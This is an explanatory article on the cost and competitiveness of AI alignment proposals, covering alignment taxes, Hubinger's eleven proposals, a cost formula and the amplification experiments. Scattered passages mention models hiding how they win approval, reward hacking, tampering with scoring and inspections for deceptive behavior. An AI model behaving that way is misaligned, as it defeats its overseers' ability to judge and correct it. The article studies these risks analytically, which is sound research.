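# Training and performance competitiveness of proposals for aligning advanced AI

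## What makes an alignment proposal competitive

AI alignment is the effort to build AI systems that do what their developers and users intend. An alignment proposal is a plan for training such a system, and it is competitive if developers can follow it without falling far behind developers who don't. Much of the research concerns systems whose work people can no longer judge without help, such as a million-line program or a proof that only a few specialists could follow. Methods that use AI to help people judge such work are called scalable oversight.

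In amplification, a person answers a hard question by putting sub-questions to copies of the model, and the model then learns to give the resulting answer directly. In debate, two models argue before a weaker judge, whose verdict is the reward. Recursive reward modeling trains agents on simpler tasks so that they can help people evaluate the next, more capable agent. More simply, a developer can train a model only to imitate people, or reward each step that an overseer approves. All of these may require extra model runs or human hours, and some may produce a less capable system.

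An alignment method that works may still go unused if its alignment tax is too high. This tax is any extra cost, delay or loss of performance that comes from aligning a system. Jan Leike, who then worked on alignment at OpenAI, gave the commercial reason in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. If several companies have roughly equal models and one sells a better-aligned version that does worse at some task, customers who care about that task can go elsewhere. Switching is easy when models are accessed over the internet. Leike thought even a 10% tax might be prohibitive. His example was OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with stricter safety limits than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and was less widely adopted, though he granted that the products also differed in other ways. Buyers still pay attention to price. According to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before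 IPO* (2026), an early investor in Anthropic saw a risk in customers realizing how much they spend on its model, Claude.

Developers feel the same pressure from each other. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's account of its safety plans, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) warn of a possible race to the bottom and call for common standards to prevent it. They also find it plausible that powerful AI will arrive by 2030, so they favor safeguards that fit easily into companies' existing training process. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) interprets Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing to mean that the company will slow its most advanced work only as part of an industry-wide effort.

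### How developers train a leading model in 2026

The useful baseline for judging an alignment proposal's competitiveness is the strongest model that the same developer could train with the same resources but without the alignment method. In 2026, developers build such models in stages.

Pretraining first trains a neural network to predict the next token, a word or part of one, in an enormous body of text. Claude Opus 5's training data contains more than 10 trillion tokens of text, according to Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026). The resulting model contains a great deal of knowledge but has no particular tendency to be helpful. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it on examples of instructions with good responses. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026), a tutorial for engineers, treats this step as a prerequisite for holding a conversation or using software tools.

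The next stage is reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model so that outputs with a high reward become more likely. Its older form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, bases the reward on people's preferences. Labelers compare alternative answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from many such choices to predict which answers people will prefer. It can then score new answers without asking anyone, so a limited set of human choices supports a far larger number of automatic scores. Developers can reduce human labeling further by having a model make the comparisons instead, which is called AI feedback.

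The newer form is outcome-based reinforcement learning, which rewards a model only for the final result of a long chain of steps. Often a program gives the reward, for instance by comparing a final number with the known answer. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) describes one such setup. For each math problem, the model writes 16 attempts, each with up to 12,288 tokens of reasoning and 2,048 tokens of solution. The training algorithm then computes how far each attempt's reward is above or below the average for that problem. If a correct attempt earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and four of the 16 are correct, the average is 0.25. The correct attempts then get +0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25, and the update makes the tokens in the correct attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely. If all 16 succeed or all fail,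 every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. A single training step covers 48 problems, which means 768 attempts and up to 11 million tokens, without any human judging the attempts.

This last stage has grown fast. Khatri and colleagues report that the Chinese company DeepSeek spent 100,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) on reinforcement learning for its R1-Zero model, 3.75% of the amount used for pretraining. They also report that OpenAI's reinforcement learning compute rose more than tenfold from its o1 model to o3. According to heise online's summary, *AI Safety Report 2026*, the International AI Safety Report 2026 finds that capability gains come increasingly from work after pretraining. An alignment method that gives up outcome rewards therefore competes against a baseline that relies on them more every year.

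Preference training works poorly when labelers cannot tell which answer is better, as does outcome training when there is no reliable way to check answers. Leike predicted that once models take on tasks that people struggle to evaluate, developers will want to use AI-assisted evaluation to train them. Scalable oversight is meant for these cases, and its costs add to or replace those of the stages above.

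### Three ways of dividing the cost

The vocabulary for discussing competitiveness dates mostly from 2020. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, distinguished training competitiveness from performance competitiveness. A proposal is training competitive if a team, or a group of teams, with a reasonable lead could use its training method without losing that entire lead. It is performance competitive if, assuming the method works, the finished system could do the jobs that people want advanced AI for, which Hubinger described as the economic niches that such AI would fill.

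Training and performance competitiveness are both thresholds, and the training threshold depends on the size of a developer's lead. A developer a year ahead could use a method that takes four extra months and stay ahead, but one only six weeks ahead would lose its lead. Leads may well be short. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) lists four flagship releases in July 2026 alone: Claude Fable 5 on the 1st, GPT-5.6 on the 9th, the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 on the 16th and Claude Opus 5 on the 24th. Release dates are only a rough guide, since a company may hold a stronger model back, but they suggest that Hubinger's definition depends a good deal on what counts as a "reasonable lead".

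Hubinger also explains why safety alone is not enough. A proposal to do nothing is safe in that it causes no catastrophe, but it doesn't change what other developers do. To be useful, a safe system has to show how others could build one, be capable enough to help with further alignment research, or give its makers a decisive advantage they can use to reduce the danger.

Two months before Hubinger's paper, Kokotajlo (2020) divided competitiveness into three types in *Three kinds of competitiveness*. A system is performance-competitive if it does the relevant tasks about as well as its rivals, cost-competitive if it costs no more to build or operate, and date-competitive if it arrives no later. Which type decides the outcome depends on the contest. Kokotajlo imagines a world in which the first system past a certain level improves itself so quickly that its owners gain control. In that world,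 a project whose system is twice as capable at half the price, but 100 days late, loses. If AI agents instead take over the economy gradually over decades, 100 days hardly matter, while price and quality matter a lot. In a long struggle between powerful factions, each wants the cleverest advisers it can get and cares much less what they cost.

Leike's division is the most practical of the three, and he gave figures from OpenAI's work. A performance tax is a drop in what the model can do. A development tax is the researcher time, compute and pay for human feedback spent on alignment. For InstructGPT, the company's first widely used model trained on human preferences, Leike roughly guessed that this tax was 5–20% of the development cost of GPT-3, the model it was built on. A time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time needed to turn a pretrained model into one fit for release. This took about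 nine months for GPT-3 and later about three, because the team could reuse data and code.

| What the developer loses | Hubinger | Kokotajlo | Leike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money and labor to build the system | Training competitiveness | Cost | Development tax |
| Time before release | Training competitiveness | Date | Time-to-deployment tax |
| Money to run the system | Performance competitiveness | Cost | Performance tax, as extra compute |
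| Quality of the system's work | Performance competitiveness | Performance | Performance tax |

The two sets of terms only partly match. Kokotajlo's "cost" covers both building and operating a system, so it includes parts of both training and performance competitiveness in Hubinger's terms. Hubinger's "lead" combines money and time, which is reasonable as long as a developer can spend money to save time, but more money does not always speed up human judgment.

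The three authors also use different points of comparison. Hubinger measures a system against the jobs people want done, Kokotajlo against rival systems, and Leike against an unaligned version of the same model. For Leike that version was usually the raw pretrained model, and on this measure the benefits of alignment often offset its drawbacks. In OpenAI's tests, people preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. That is a large negative tax, but no serious competitor in 2026 sells a raw pretrained model. Ordinary preference training gives a proposal no advantage over a fully trained rival, because the rival has it too.

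### Converting lost performance into compute

Leike's most useful step is to measure lost performance by the extra compute needed to make up for it. If an unaligned model scores Z on some capability, and the aligned model scores lower but can reach Z by using T% more compute each time it is run, the performance tax is T%.

The simplest way to spend more is best-of-n: the model writes n answers and a selection step keeps the best. If the aligned model always needs best-of-2 to match its rival, it runs twice where the rival runs once, and the tax is 100%. For a model that needs best-of-4 on a tenth of all tasks, Leike multiplies 4 by 10% and arrives at 40%. That figure counts all four runs, including the one that the unaligned model would have made anyway. Over a hundred tasks the aligned model makes 90 single runs and 40 runs on the ten hard ones, 130 altogether against the rival's 100. The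 extra is 30%. In general, if a share q of tasks needs n runs,

tax = q × (n − 1),

which gives 100% for the first case and 30% for the second. Leike's way of counting the second case would have put the first at 200%.

The conversion leaves out the work of picking the best answer, which may be trivial when a program can test each one but considerable when an expert has to. It is also valid only if more attempts will close the gap. If the aligned model never produces a good answer to some kind of question, no value of n helps, and the tax on that capability is infinite.

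A tax that would make a commercial product uncompetitive can be tolerable elsewhere. Leike considers AI systems that do alignment research inside a company, where they don't have to compete for customers. Suppose that, without a tax, this research would take 1% of the development cost of the next model. A 1,000% tax would add 10 percentage points, bringing the total to 11%. Leike concludes that, under some assumptions, a performance tax of ten or even a hundred times would be acceptable for this purpose. Delay would still be harmful, because the research has to keep up with the systems it is about, and the calculation fails if each generation's tax carries over into the next.

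### Whether training and performance are one axis or two

A commenter on the online version of Hubinger's paper doubted that training competitiveness and performance competitiveness are distinct. The commenter argued that, for all eleven proposals, more training seems to keep improving performance, however much the developer has already spent. A flaw in a method then appears as weak performance if the budget is fixed, or as expensive training if the developer spends enough to make up for it. On this view, both kinds of competitiveness reduce to how efficiently a method turns resources into performance.

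One commenter replied that most training setups eventually stop improving, as the playing strength of DeepMind's game program AlphaZero did, and then need a better algorithm. The objector accepted this for an individual model but not for a family of models, noting that GPT-3 cost more to train than GPT-2 and was better, and that training costs limit how large a model a developer can afford. Another commenter answered that training is a one-time cost while weak performance is a continuing disadvantage, so poor training competitiveness is the lesser problem.

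The experiments by Khatri and colleagues, which took more than 400,000 GPU-hours, bear directly on the flattening. They trained models on math problems with automatically checked answers and fitted the pass rate R to the training compute C with an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here R₀ is the starting pass rate, A is the ceiling the curve approaches, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve climbs. Ceiling and speed are separate parameters, and training recipes differed in both. Computing one layer of the network at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, while other choices mostly changed the speed. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed early progress but raised the ceiling, so the better method looked worse when little compute was used. *Reinforcement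 Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to cover this work, describes the two goals, a higher ceiling and faster convergence, as often conflated.

Suppose two methods have ceilings of 0.61 and 0.52, and both start at 0.20 with B = 1 and the same C_mid. To reach a pass rate of 0.50, the first needs 2.7 times C_mid and the second needs 15 times. For targets up to 0.50, the objector is right that the second method only needs more compute, about five and a half times as much at 0.50. The one-axis view fails at a target of 0.55, which the second method can't reach with any amount of compute because its ceiling is 0.52.

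There is also evidence for the objector's answer about families of models. When the same team trained a larger model, it overtook the smaller one with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute and was heading for a much higher ceiling. A developer can therefore get past some ceilings by choosing a larger model, though it costs more to pretrain. This does not help if the ceiling comes from the method itself. For example, if a judge cannot tell right answers from wrong ones, training a larger student does not make the judge more accurate.

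These results may not carry over to alignment proposals. Any S-shaped curve has a ceiling, so fitting one does not prove that performance has a limit, although curves fitted to the early part of a run closely predicted the later part. None of the recipes was an alignment method. Once the team had combined its best choices into one recipe, undoing any one of them barely moved the ceiling, so a low ceiling in an early experiment on debate or amplification could come from an engineering fault that can be fixed.

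The reply that developers pay for training only once is weaker, because they replace their models so quickly that they pay for it again and again. The research group Epoch AI compared three companies' 2025 spending on research and development compute, which includes training, with their spending on running models for customers. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion and $2.7 billion, though Epoch calls these figures somewhat speculative because they rest on press reports. Public filings showed $142 million and $38 million for MiniMax over three quarters, and $183 million and $9 million for Z.ai over half a year. A 10% surcharge on all of Anthropic's development compute would have cost it $410 million that year, compared with $270 million for a 10% surcharge on running its models. An oversight method's real training surcharge would be smaller because it affects only part of training, and running costs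 grow with the number of customers, but the training expense would still recur. A better reason to assess training and performance competitiveness separately is that a method may put a ceiling on performance.

### A common cost notation

To compare schemes as different as debate and imitation, it helps to write the cost of each in the same terms:

cost = N × (m × g × c + f × h × w)

N is the number of answers judged during training, g is the number of tokens in one answer, and c is the price of a token. The compute multiplier m is the number of tokens spent on producing and judging one training answer, divided by the number needed just to produce it. The share of answers that people judge is f, the minutes one human judgment takes is h, and the wage per minute is w.

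Outcome-based training with an automatic checker has m close to 1 and f at zero. In preference training, f is small but above zero, since people judge a sample and the reward model scores the rest. The reward model has to read each answer, so m is between 1 and 2, depending on how much compute reading an answer takes compared with writing one. Scalable oversight raises m because each judgment uses several model runs, in the hope of keeping f and h low or of getting correct judgments at all.

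Some round figures, again invented, show which terms matter. Suppose a developer trains on a million answers of 10,000 tokens each, at $2 per million tokens. With m = 1, the compute costs $20,000. If people judge 1% of the answers, at ten minutes each and a dollar a minute, the labor costs $100,000. Judging only 0.2% of the answers would cost as much as generating all of them, and at the 1% rate, m could rise to 5 before compute cost as much as labor. A scheme that multiplies model runs can therefore be cheap if it saves people's time, while long expert judgments can make a scheme expensive even if it adds little compute.

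N is easy to overlook, but if the model learns less from each judgment under some scheme, the developer needs more judgments, and both terms in the bracket grow in proportion. The formula leaves out pretraining, which the schemes largely share, and the time researchers spend getting a method to work. It includes calendar time only indirectly, through the hours of judging needed before release. If a scheme lowers the limit on what the finished system can do, no value of N makes up for it. The formula therefore leaves this out, and each scheme needs a separate entry for what its finished system cannot do.

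## The published ratings of eleven proposals

Hubinger rated eleven proposals on training and performance competitiveness. He described his own version of each and warned that its inventors might not endorse it. Most combine a training method with an inspection of the model for deceptive or catastrophic behavior. In the simplest kind of inspection, people examine the finished model with transparency tools, which show what a neural network computes internally. In intermittent oversight, a person assisted by a previous version of the model inspects the current one at intervals during training. Relaxed adversarial training makes the result of the inspection part of the training objective, so the model learns both to do its task and to pass the inspection.

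Five of the proposals are forms of amplification. In the basic form, imitative amplification, the model learns to copy the answers of the person it assists. Without limit, this process would lead to HCH ("Humans Consulting HCH"), an imagined endless tree of people who ask each other questions. Approval-based amplification rewards the model for answers that the assisted person approves of. Another version keeps imitation but also rewards the model when its answers help the person do well in some environment, such as a game. In the last version, the developer trains a separate agent by reinforcement learning, and the question-answering model learns to help the person predict the agent's behavior. The developer then discards the agent and deploys only the question-answering model.

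| Proposal | Training competitiveness | Performance competitiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with transparency tools | Possibly poor if suitable environments are hard to simulate. This matters little if advanced AI requires such training anyway. | Good if some environment rewards all the behavior people want. |
| Imitative amplification with intermittent oversight | Probably good for intellectual tasks but not for fine motor control, provided that models can pass the checks. | Good if people can always break hard tasks into easier ones. |
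| Imitative amplification with relaxed adversarial training | Same conditions, with more oversight to pay for. Better if training on the check makes it easier to pass. | Same condition. |
| Approval-based amplification with relaxed adversarial training | Better than imitation if judging is easier than doing. Worse if models learn to hide how they win approval. | Better than imitation if people recognize good ideas they would not have had. Worse if convincing but bad ideas win approval. |
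| Microscope AI | Probably good for training the model. Extracting its knowledge depends on the tools. | Good if better-informed people can do the job without AI agents. |
| STEM AI | Depends on how hard scientific problems are to learn compared with language or robotics. | Good for scientific and technical gains, poor for general use. |
| Narrow reward modeling with transparency tools | Good if reward modeling is an efficient way to teach poorly defined tasks. | Good if general systems are infeasible or the economy does not need them. |
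| Recursive reward modeling with relaxed adversarial training | Good if reward modeling can train one general model for many such tasks. | Potentially better than imitation or approval, unless the models involved compete for control. |
| Debate with transparency tools | Promising as self-play, but a human judge limits the data. | Strong in theory, perhaps less so in practice. |
| Amplification with an added reinforcement learning objective | Better than imitation alone if the added task resembles the imitation task. Running the environment costs extra. | Same as imitative amplification if the imitation objective dominates at the end. |
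| Amplification alongside reinforcement learning | Good if the question-answering model can learn to predict the agent. Training two models costs extra. | Same as imitative amplification. |

These verdicts are conditional, and Hubinger attaches no scores, cost estimates or probabilities to them. In the Future of Life Institute interview *Evan Hubinger on Inner Alignment, Outer Alignment, and Proposals*, he said "we really don't know" how training competitive imitative amplification will be. He said it was still probably the approach he was most optimistic about, when combined with relaxed adversarial training, partly because GPT-2 and GPT-3 had learned so well from the similar task of predicting text.

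He left open whether advanced AI would need reinforcement learning or whether predicting text would be enough. Leading developers now train models to predict text and then use reinforcement learning. Rivals therefore also need training environments, and the first proposal adds only the work of making those environments reward honesty and cooperation.

### Feedback, data and theoretical limits

Several ratings favor methods that need feedback over methods that need demonstrations. In imitative amplification, someone has to write a good answer for the model to copy. Approval-based methods and reward modeling need only a judgment of the model's own answer, which Hubinger expects to be easier to collect. This lowers h, the minutes of human work per item. If an expert needs an hour to write an answer and five minutes to judge one, 10,000 demonstrations take 10,000 hours and 10,000 judgments take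 about 830.

The saving may be smaller than that. A commenter told Hubinger that a judgment may be just a yes or no, whereas a demonstration shows the whole behavior. If the model needs more than twelve judgments to learn what one demonstration would teach it, the expert's time is better spent writing answers. Hubinger replied that evaluation often gives the model more information than demonstration does, and cited reinforcement learning compared with copying behavior as an example. He also acknowledged in the paper that a strong language model might measure the distance between two answers well enough to make imitation efficient. The comparison therefore depends on how N, the number of answers judged, differs between the methods, and Hubinger has no data on that.

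Human judges are also slow. Debate resembles the self-play that produced champion programs for Go and StarCraft, but those programs could play millions of games without waiting for a person to decide who had won. Hubinger suggested replacing the judge with a model trained to predict the judge's decisions, though he thought this might create its own safety and competitiveness problems. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) provides evidence that a machine judge can work. The study used debate during reinforcement learning from AI feedback and found that it reduced reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward without doing the task well. Debate also raised the trained model's peak accuracy and prevented the decline that otherwise followed. The speed of human judges therefore need not limit the amount of data, at least for tasks where a model judges well enough.

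Hubinger mostly judges performance by what each method would produce if training went on forever. Imitative amplification would be as capable as HCH, a tree of people who divide up the work, so it fails if some important task requires an insight that no such tree could reproduce. Approval-based amplification and recursive reward modeling lead to trees in which trained models sit between the people and may contribute ideas that no person would have had. Recursive reward modeling can also teach long-term strategies that approval of single steps would not reward. Debate does best by this standard because ideal debaters could in theory settle a very large class of problems. Later work on obfuscated arguments found this reasoning too optimistic.

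The performance column contains fewer independent judgments than rows, because four of the five forms of amplification lead to HCH, at least when imitation dominates by the end of training. One discovery about what people can and cannot break into parts would therefore change all four verdicts. Hubinger said that many of the proposals he left out were further combinations of the same components, such as recursive reward modeling with intermittent oversight.

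### Proposals that restrict what the system does

Microscope AI, STEM AI and narrow reward modeling aim to make the system safer by leaving out some of a general agent's abilities. Their competitiveness therefore depends largely on the value of those abilities, which progress since 2020 has increased.

Microscope AI produces knowledge for people to use and leaves all decisions to them. A developer trains a model to predict data and uses transparency tools to confirm that it is only predicting, not searching for ways to reach a goal. People then use the tools to find out what the model has learned about the data. The idea comes from the interpretability researcher Chris Olah, who compared a network to a telescope, through which an observer may learn something about the instrument but learns far more about the stars. Hubinger sees a difficulty in ruling out search, because a good model of the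 world can probably answer questions such as "What is the best action for this person to take?", and answering them involves searching for good actions. Forbidding such questions would remove some of the most useful ones.

Hubinger called performance perhaps the biggest question mark about microscope AI. It might serve well where a few decisions matter a great deal, as in running a company or planning AI research, because a human decision-maker is then a small expense. Some customers might also pay more to deal with a person. Human time becomes a large expense when there are many small decisions. At the invented prices from the cost notation, answering a million customer questions at five minutes each would cost $5 million in human time, while a model writing 1,000 tokens per answer would cost $2,000. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Hubinger gave the example of managing a factory,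 where people may be too slow.

Later progress helped the first half of this proposal, training a predictive model, much more than the second, extracting the model's knowledge. Predictive models can now be trained at enormous scale, and training one is the first stage of building every leading system. Extracting their knowledge is harder. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, describe sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into recognizable concepts, as facing significant challenges of scaling and evaluation. Companies also turn the same predictive models into agents, so a company that stopped after pretraining to study the model would have spent most of the money needed to build an agent without getting one. The closest newer proposal is Scientist AI, a system meant to explain observations and answer questions, with explicit uncertainty,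 but not to act. Dung and Mai expect it to be substantially less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future.

In STEM AI, the developer trains a system only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics and uses transparency tools to make sure that it models nothing else. A system that has little information about people should be worse at deceiving them. Hubinger thought that work on protein folding or nanotechnology could bring larger economic gains than any other form of advanced AI. But because the system's safety depends on not modeling people, it cannot help align later systems with them, as every other proposal on his list could. It might also produce technology that makes dangerous AI easier to build. A commenter on Hubinger's article doubted that the restriction could work, arguing that useful science takes a human perspective, so a STEM AI would either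 model people or be bad at science.

The way developers now train models for mathematics gives the commenter some support. Khatri and colleagues, for example, ran their reinforcement learning on models that had already learned from general text. A developer of STEM AI would have to do without most of that text or filter out everything about people, including much of the language in which scientists explain their work. The success of general models raises the standard for a model trained only on science, though it doesn't prove that such a model must be weak. The case for STEM AI is probably strongest for problems like protein folding, where the data contain little about people and the result is valuable by itself.

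Narrow reward modeling confines an agent to one domain. The developer trains a reward model on human feedback, together with an agent that pursues the reward and learns to halt in situations too unlike its training. People inspect both models with transparency tools. Myopic training, which rewards each step or episode on its own, can make that inspection easier, but Hubinger warned that requiring it might rule out many domains. He wrote that the proposal's performance depends on whether truly general AI is feasible and economically necessary.

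General systems have since proved feasible, and developers have adopted reward modeling without restricting their models to narrow domains. Dung and Mai describe reinforcement learning from human feedback as a default part of training for many language models, with only a moderate cost. This supports Hubinger's hope that reward modeling would be an efficient way to teach poorly defined tasks. But it also removes the narrow version's advantage, since a rival can use the same technique on a general model that does not stop whenever a customer asks for something unusual. Halting may still be worth the lost business where mistakes are very expensive.

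### Other ratings

Kokotajlo had already rated three broad approaches on performance, cost and date, in what he called "mere hot takes". He considered amplification decently date-competitive but weaker on cost and performance. He thought value learning, which trains leading systems to have human values, would be slow to get right but fairly cheap, with little loss of performance. He rated impact regularization, which makes a system avoid large effects on the world, as good on cost and fairly good on date. Its performance depended on the job, since a system advising a world leader, for example, is of little use if it can't have a large effect on events.

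In Kokotajlo's scenario of very rapid self-improvement, amplification's weaknesses hardly matter. He assumed that amplification could reach the level of ability at which such improvement begins, and that the first project to reach it would attract enough investment to cover the extra cost. But he did not argue that amplification could reach that level, and Hubinger left open whether HCH is that capable.

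In a comment under Hubinger's article, one reader graded all eleven proposals on "taking-over-the-world competitiveness" and on whether the system would be trustworthy in unfamiliar situations. Competitiveness was high for plain reinforcement learning and for narrow and recursive reward modeling. It was medium for most forms of amplification, medium-low for debate and for amplification alongside reinforcement learning, low for STEM AI and very low for microscope AI. Only microscope AI got a high trust grade, and plain reinforcement learning got the lowest. The reader described the grades as raw feelings, and they are useful mainly as one informed person's impression. Asked why narrow reward modeling earned medium trust, the reader answered that recursion seemed more trouble than it was worth, but admitted that the proposal's short description might obscure important unsolved problems.

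In 2025, Dung and Mai rated seven alignment techniques on seven ways they might fail, including a "safety tax" so high that developers would refuse to accept it. They considered the tax low for learning from human or AI feedback, which also makes products more useful. They also rated it low for weak-to-strong generalization, in which a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model, and for representation engineering, which changes behavior by adjusting a network's internal activity. They were unsure about debate. Its many rounds and human judge make it expensive, but reward models could replace the judge, or a small amount of debate training might be enough. They rated the tax high for amplification and Scientist AI. The techniques with a low tax also tended to fail under the same conditions, so combining them adds less protection than it would if they failed independently.

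Dung and Mai's verdict on amplification assumes a labor-intensive version of the method, in which a person breaks down every task, so f is 1 in the cost notation. Hubinger had noted that the model can take the person's place part of the time, and more often when it is confident, which lowers f. If people handle one task in a hundred, the labor falls by 99%. Dung and Mai also expect a ceiling on performance, because some tasks may become too complex for people to divide. This is the stronger of their two reasons, because reducing the labor would not remove the ceiling. They call their analysis highly exploratory, and it is not entirely consistent. In the table, they mark representation engineering as having no problem with the tax, but in the discussion they call its tax moderate.

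### Criticisms of the ratings

A performance rating assumes by definition that the method works, so it can sound like good news about a method that nobody has made work. According to *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), researchers had not yet evaluated iterated amplification or recursive reward modeling on realistic tasks, and debate had helped judges when the AI knew something they did not but otherwise gave them little benefit. Hubinger did assess safety separately, and it makes sense to ask whether a method would be worth having before spending years on it. But safety and performance are hard to assess separately. A model that wins approval with convincing nonsense is both less safe and less useful, and Hubinger counts this against its performance as well.

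Hubinger later reworked his criteria into what he called training stories. A training story describes the kind of algorithm a developer wants training to produce (the training goal) and gives reasons to expect that it will (the training rationale). Each part has to be competitive, which roughly preserves the old division, with the goal corresponding to performance and the rationale to training. The new form makes gaps in a proposal easier to see. STEM AI, for example, specifies what a model should learn from but not what kind of algorithm should result, so it is hard to say what a performance rating would measure.

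Rohin Shah raised a different objection in his summary of Hubinger's article for the *Alignment Newsletter*. Hubinger assesses part of a proposal's safety by asking what a model would do if it achieved the best possible score in training. Shah replied that such behavior can be strange in ways that may not matter. Arguably, the best possible policy under any scoring rule is to tamper with the scoring. Shah was writing about safety, but the performance verdicts depend on a similar theoretical limit, and a developer has to stop training long before reaching it.

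In the S-shaped curve of Khatri and colleagues, an argument about the limit concerns only the ceiling A, not C_mid, the compute needed for half the total gain. Suppose two methods start at a pass rate of 0.20 with B = 1. One has a ceiling of 0.90 and a C_mid of 1,000 units, and the other has a ceiling of 0.60 and a C_mid of 1. After 10 units of compute, the method with the higher ceiling has reached 0.21 and the other 0.56. The first does not catch up until about 1,330 units. Hubinger partly accepts this point, saying that debate's theoretical advantage over other methods may be very small in practice. Limits are more informative when they are low. If no tree of people could solve a kind of problem, training a model to imitate such a tree more closely will not help.

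Another reader objected that methods which wait for human feedback can't compete with self-play. A chess program that needed a person's opinion of every move would have no chance against AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself. The objection is sound wherever a program can determine who won, because human judging then adds work that self-play avoids. No program can score legal advice or a research plan this way, so a competing method would also need some source of judgment for those tasks.

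A reply to the chess example proposed that a system learn the effects of its actions from experimental data, while people judge only which effects are desirable. It conceded that people normally judge what an action will do and whether that is desirable together, and may find the two hard to separate. It added that a method that works but is expensive would still be a real advance over having none. That is true for research, but less reassuring to a company whose competitors can train on automatically checked results and sell the more capable model. Two of Hubinger's proposals allow for this competition by combining amplification with reinforcement learning, so that a model can learn from outcomes where they are available. In one of them, though, only the discarded agent is trained on those outcomes directly.

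## Amplification: imitating a human who can consult the model

All five forms of amplification on Hubinger's list start with a person, H, who answers a question with the help of a model, M. Hubinger writes Amp(M) for this procedure.

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, give the example of comparing two designs for a city's transit system. A person's snap judgment may be poor, and waiting to see how a design performs takes about ten years. Imitative amplification would handle the question like this:

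1. H asks separate copies of M how useful each design is, what it costs and what might go wrong.
2. Each copy answers only its own sub-question.
3. H weighs these answers, which includes value judgments such as how much disruption a cheaper line is worth, and writes a combined answer.
4. The developer trains M to give that combined answer directly. This step is called distillation.
5. H consults the improved M on harder questions, and the loop repeats.

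In the original scheme, M answers at random at first, so H works alone and M learns from the simple answers H gives. M can then help H answer slightly harder questions. A developer in 2026 would skip this stage by starting from a pretrained model.

Ajeya Cotra's summary of the scheme, *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, compares it to DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero, which ran its network many times to search for a good move, then trained the network to predict the result of the search. Amplification differs in that only H's choices define a good answer, whereas the rules of Go determine who has won.

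HCH is the theoretical end point of this loop, where M would answer exactly as Amp(M) does, so HCH = Amp(HCH). This equation can have more than one solution. If H passes every question on unchanged, any answer would satisfy the equation. H avoids this by asking only sub-questions that are simpler than the one H was given.

### What distillation saves and loses

Suppose a hard question splits into ten sub-questions, each of those splits into ten more, and this continues for five levels. Expanding the full tree requires 100,000 answers at the bottom and 11,111 combining steps above them. If M has already learned to answer the questions one level down, producing a training target takes only ten calls to M and one step by H.

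The developer has to train M at every level. With 10,000 targets per level, five levels take 550,000 calls, about as many as expanding five questions in full. After that, M answers each new question in a single call. These figures leave out the compute needed to update the network.

In the common notation, the compute multiplier m is about 11 if all calls are equally long. This is less severe than it sounds because ordinary reinforcement learning also generates a lot of text per problem; the math training described earlier used 16 attempts for each one. The effect on total compute depends on how large this stage is relative to pretraining. Reinforcement learning for DeepSeek's R1-Zero used 3.75% as much compute as pretraining, and multiplying that by 11 would raise the combined total by about 36%. If the two stages were equally large, the total would rise sixfold.

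The finished system is an ordinary model with an unusual training history, so it costs nothing extra to run. In her summary, Cotra therefore expects amplification to be competitive at runtime but leaves open how much training would cost.

Distillation loses some accuracy. In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, M always scored lower than the Amp(M) it was copying. Amp(M) scored slightly lower on each level than M did on the level below, because it needed several correct sub-answers at once. Small error rates can therefore grow quickly. If M gets 99% of sub-questions right and H needs ten correct answers, the combined answer is right 90% of the time. If M copies Amp(M) perfectly and the next level again needs ten correct answers, accuracy falls to 37%.

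H can guard against this by asking three copies of the model each sub-question and taking the majority answer. This takes 31 calls instead of 11. If the copies' errors were independent, accuracy after one level would be 99.7%, but copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so the real gain would be smaller.

The record of how H divided the question also disappears. M learns the answer and may reach it by a completely different route. Christiano and colleagues see this as an advantage, because treating a problem as a whole can be far more efficient than solving its parts separately. Hubinger considers such compression necessary for training competitiveness. But an overseer can no longer consult the tree to find out why M gave an answer.

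### The experiments of 2018

Christiano and colleagues tested the loop on five algorithmic tasks, such as finding the shortest path through a network of 64 points. In another task, M was given a rule that sends each of 64 items to another item, and had to find where an item ends up after up to 63 applications of the rule. To find the result of 40 applications, H asks where the item is after 20, and then where that item is after another 20. H looks at the rule itself only to find the result of a single application.

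H was a short hand-written program, so no people took part. The team trained a second network, H′, to imitate how H chose sub-questions and combined answers, so that they could call H less often. H′ then produced most of the training targets. It had to keep learning because the sub-answers it worked with changed as M improved.

M learned all five tasks. H′ needed between 6,000 and 24,000 queries to H per task, while ordinary supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct answers. If each query or answer had taken a dollar of human labor, amplification would have cost at most $24,000 per task and supervised learning more than $10 million. Learning to divide a problem took far fewer examples than learning to solve it, and the team expected the same of realistic tasks, though with much larger numbers.

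Amplification needed modestly more training steps than supervised learning and about twice the compute per question. Each target required three to ten calls to both M and H′, but the team used it for about ten training updates, so producing it took about as long as learning from it. If they had used each target only once, by the same reasoning, amplification would have needed about eleven times as much compute as supervised learning. They avoided any delay by generating targets on a second machine while training continued on the first.

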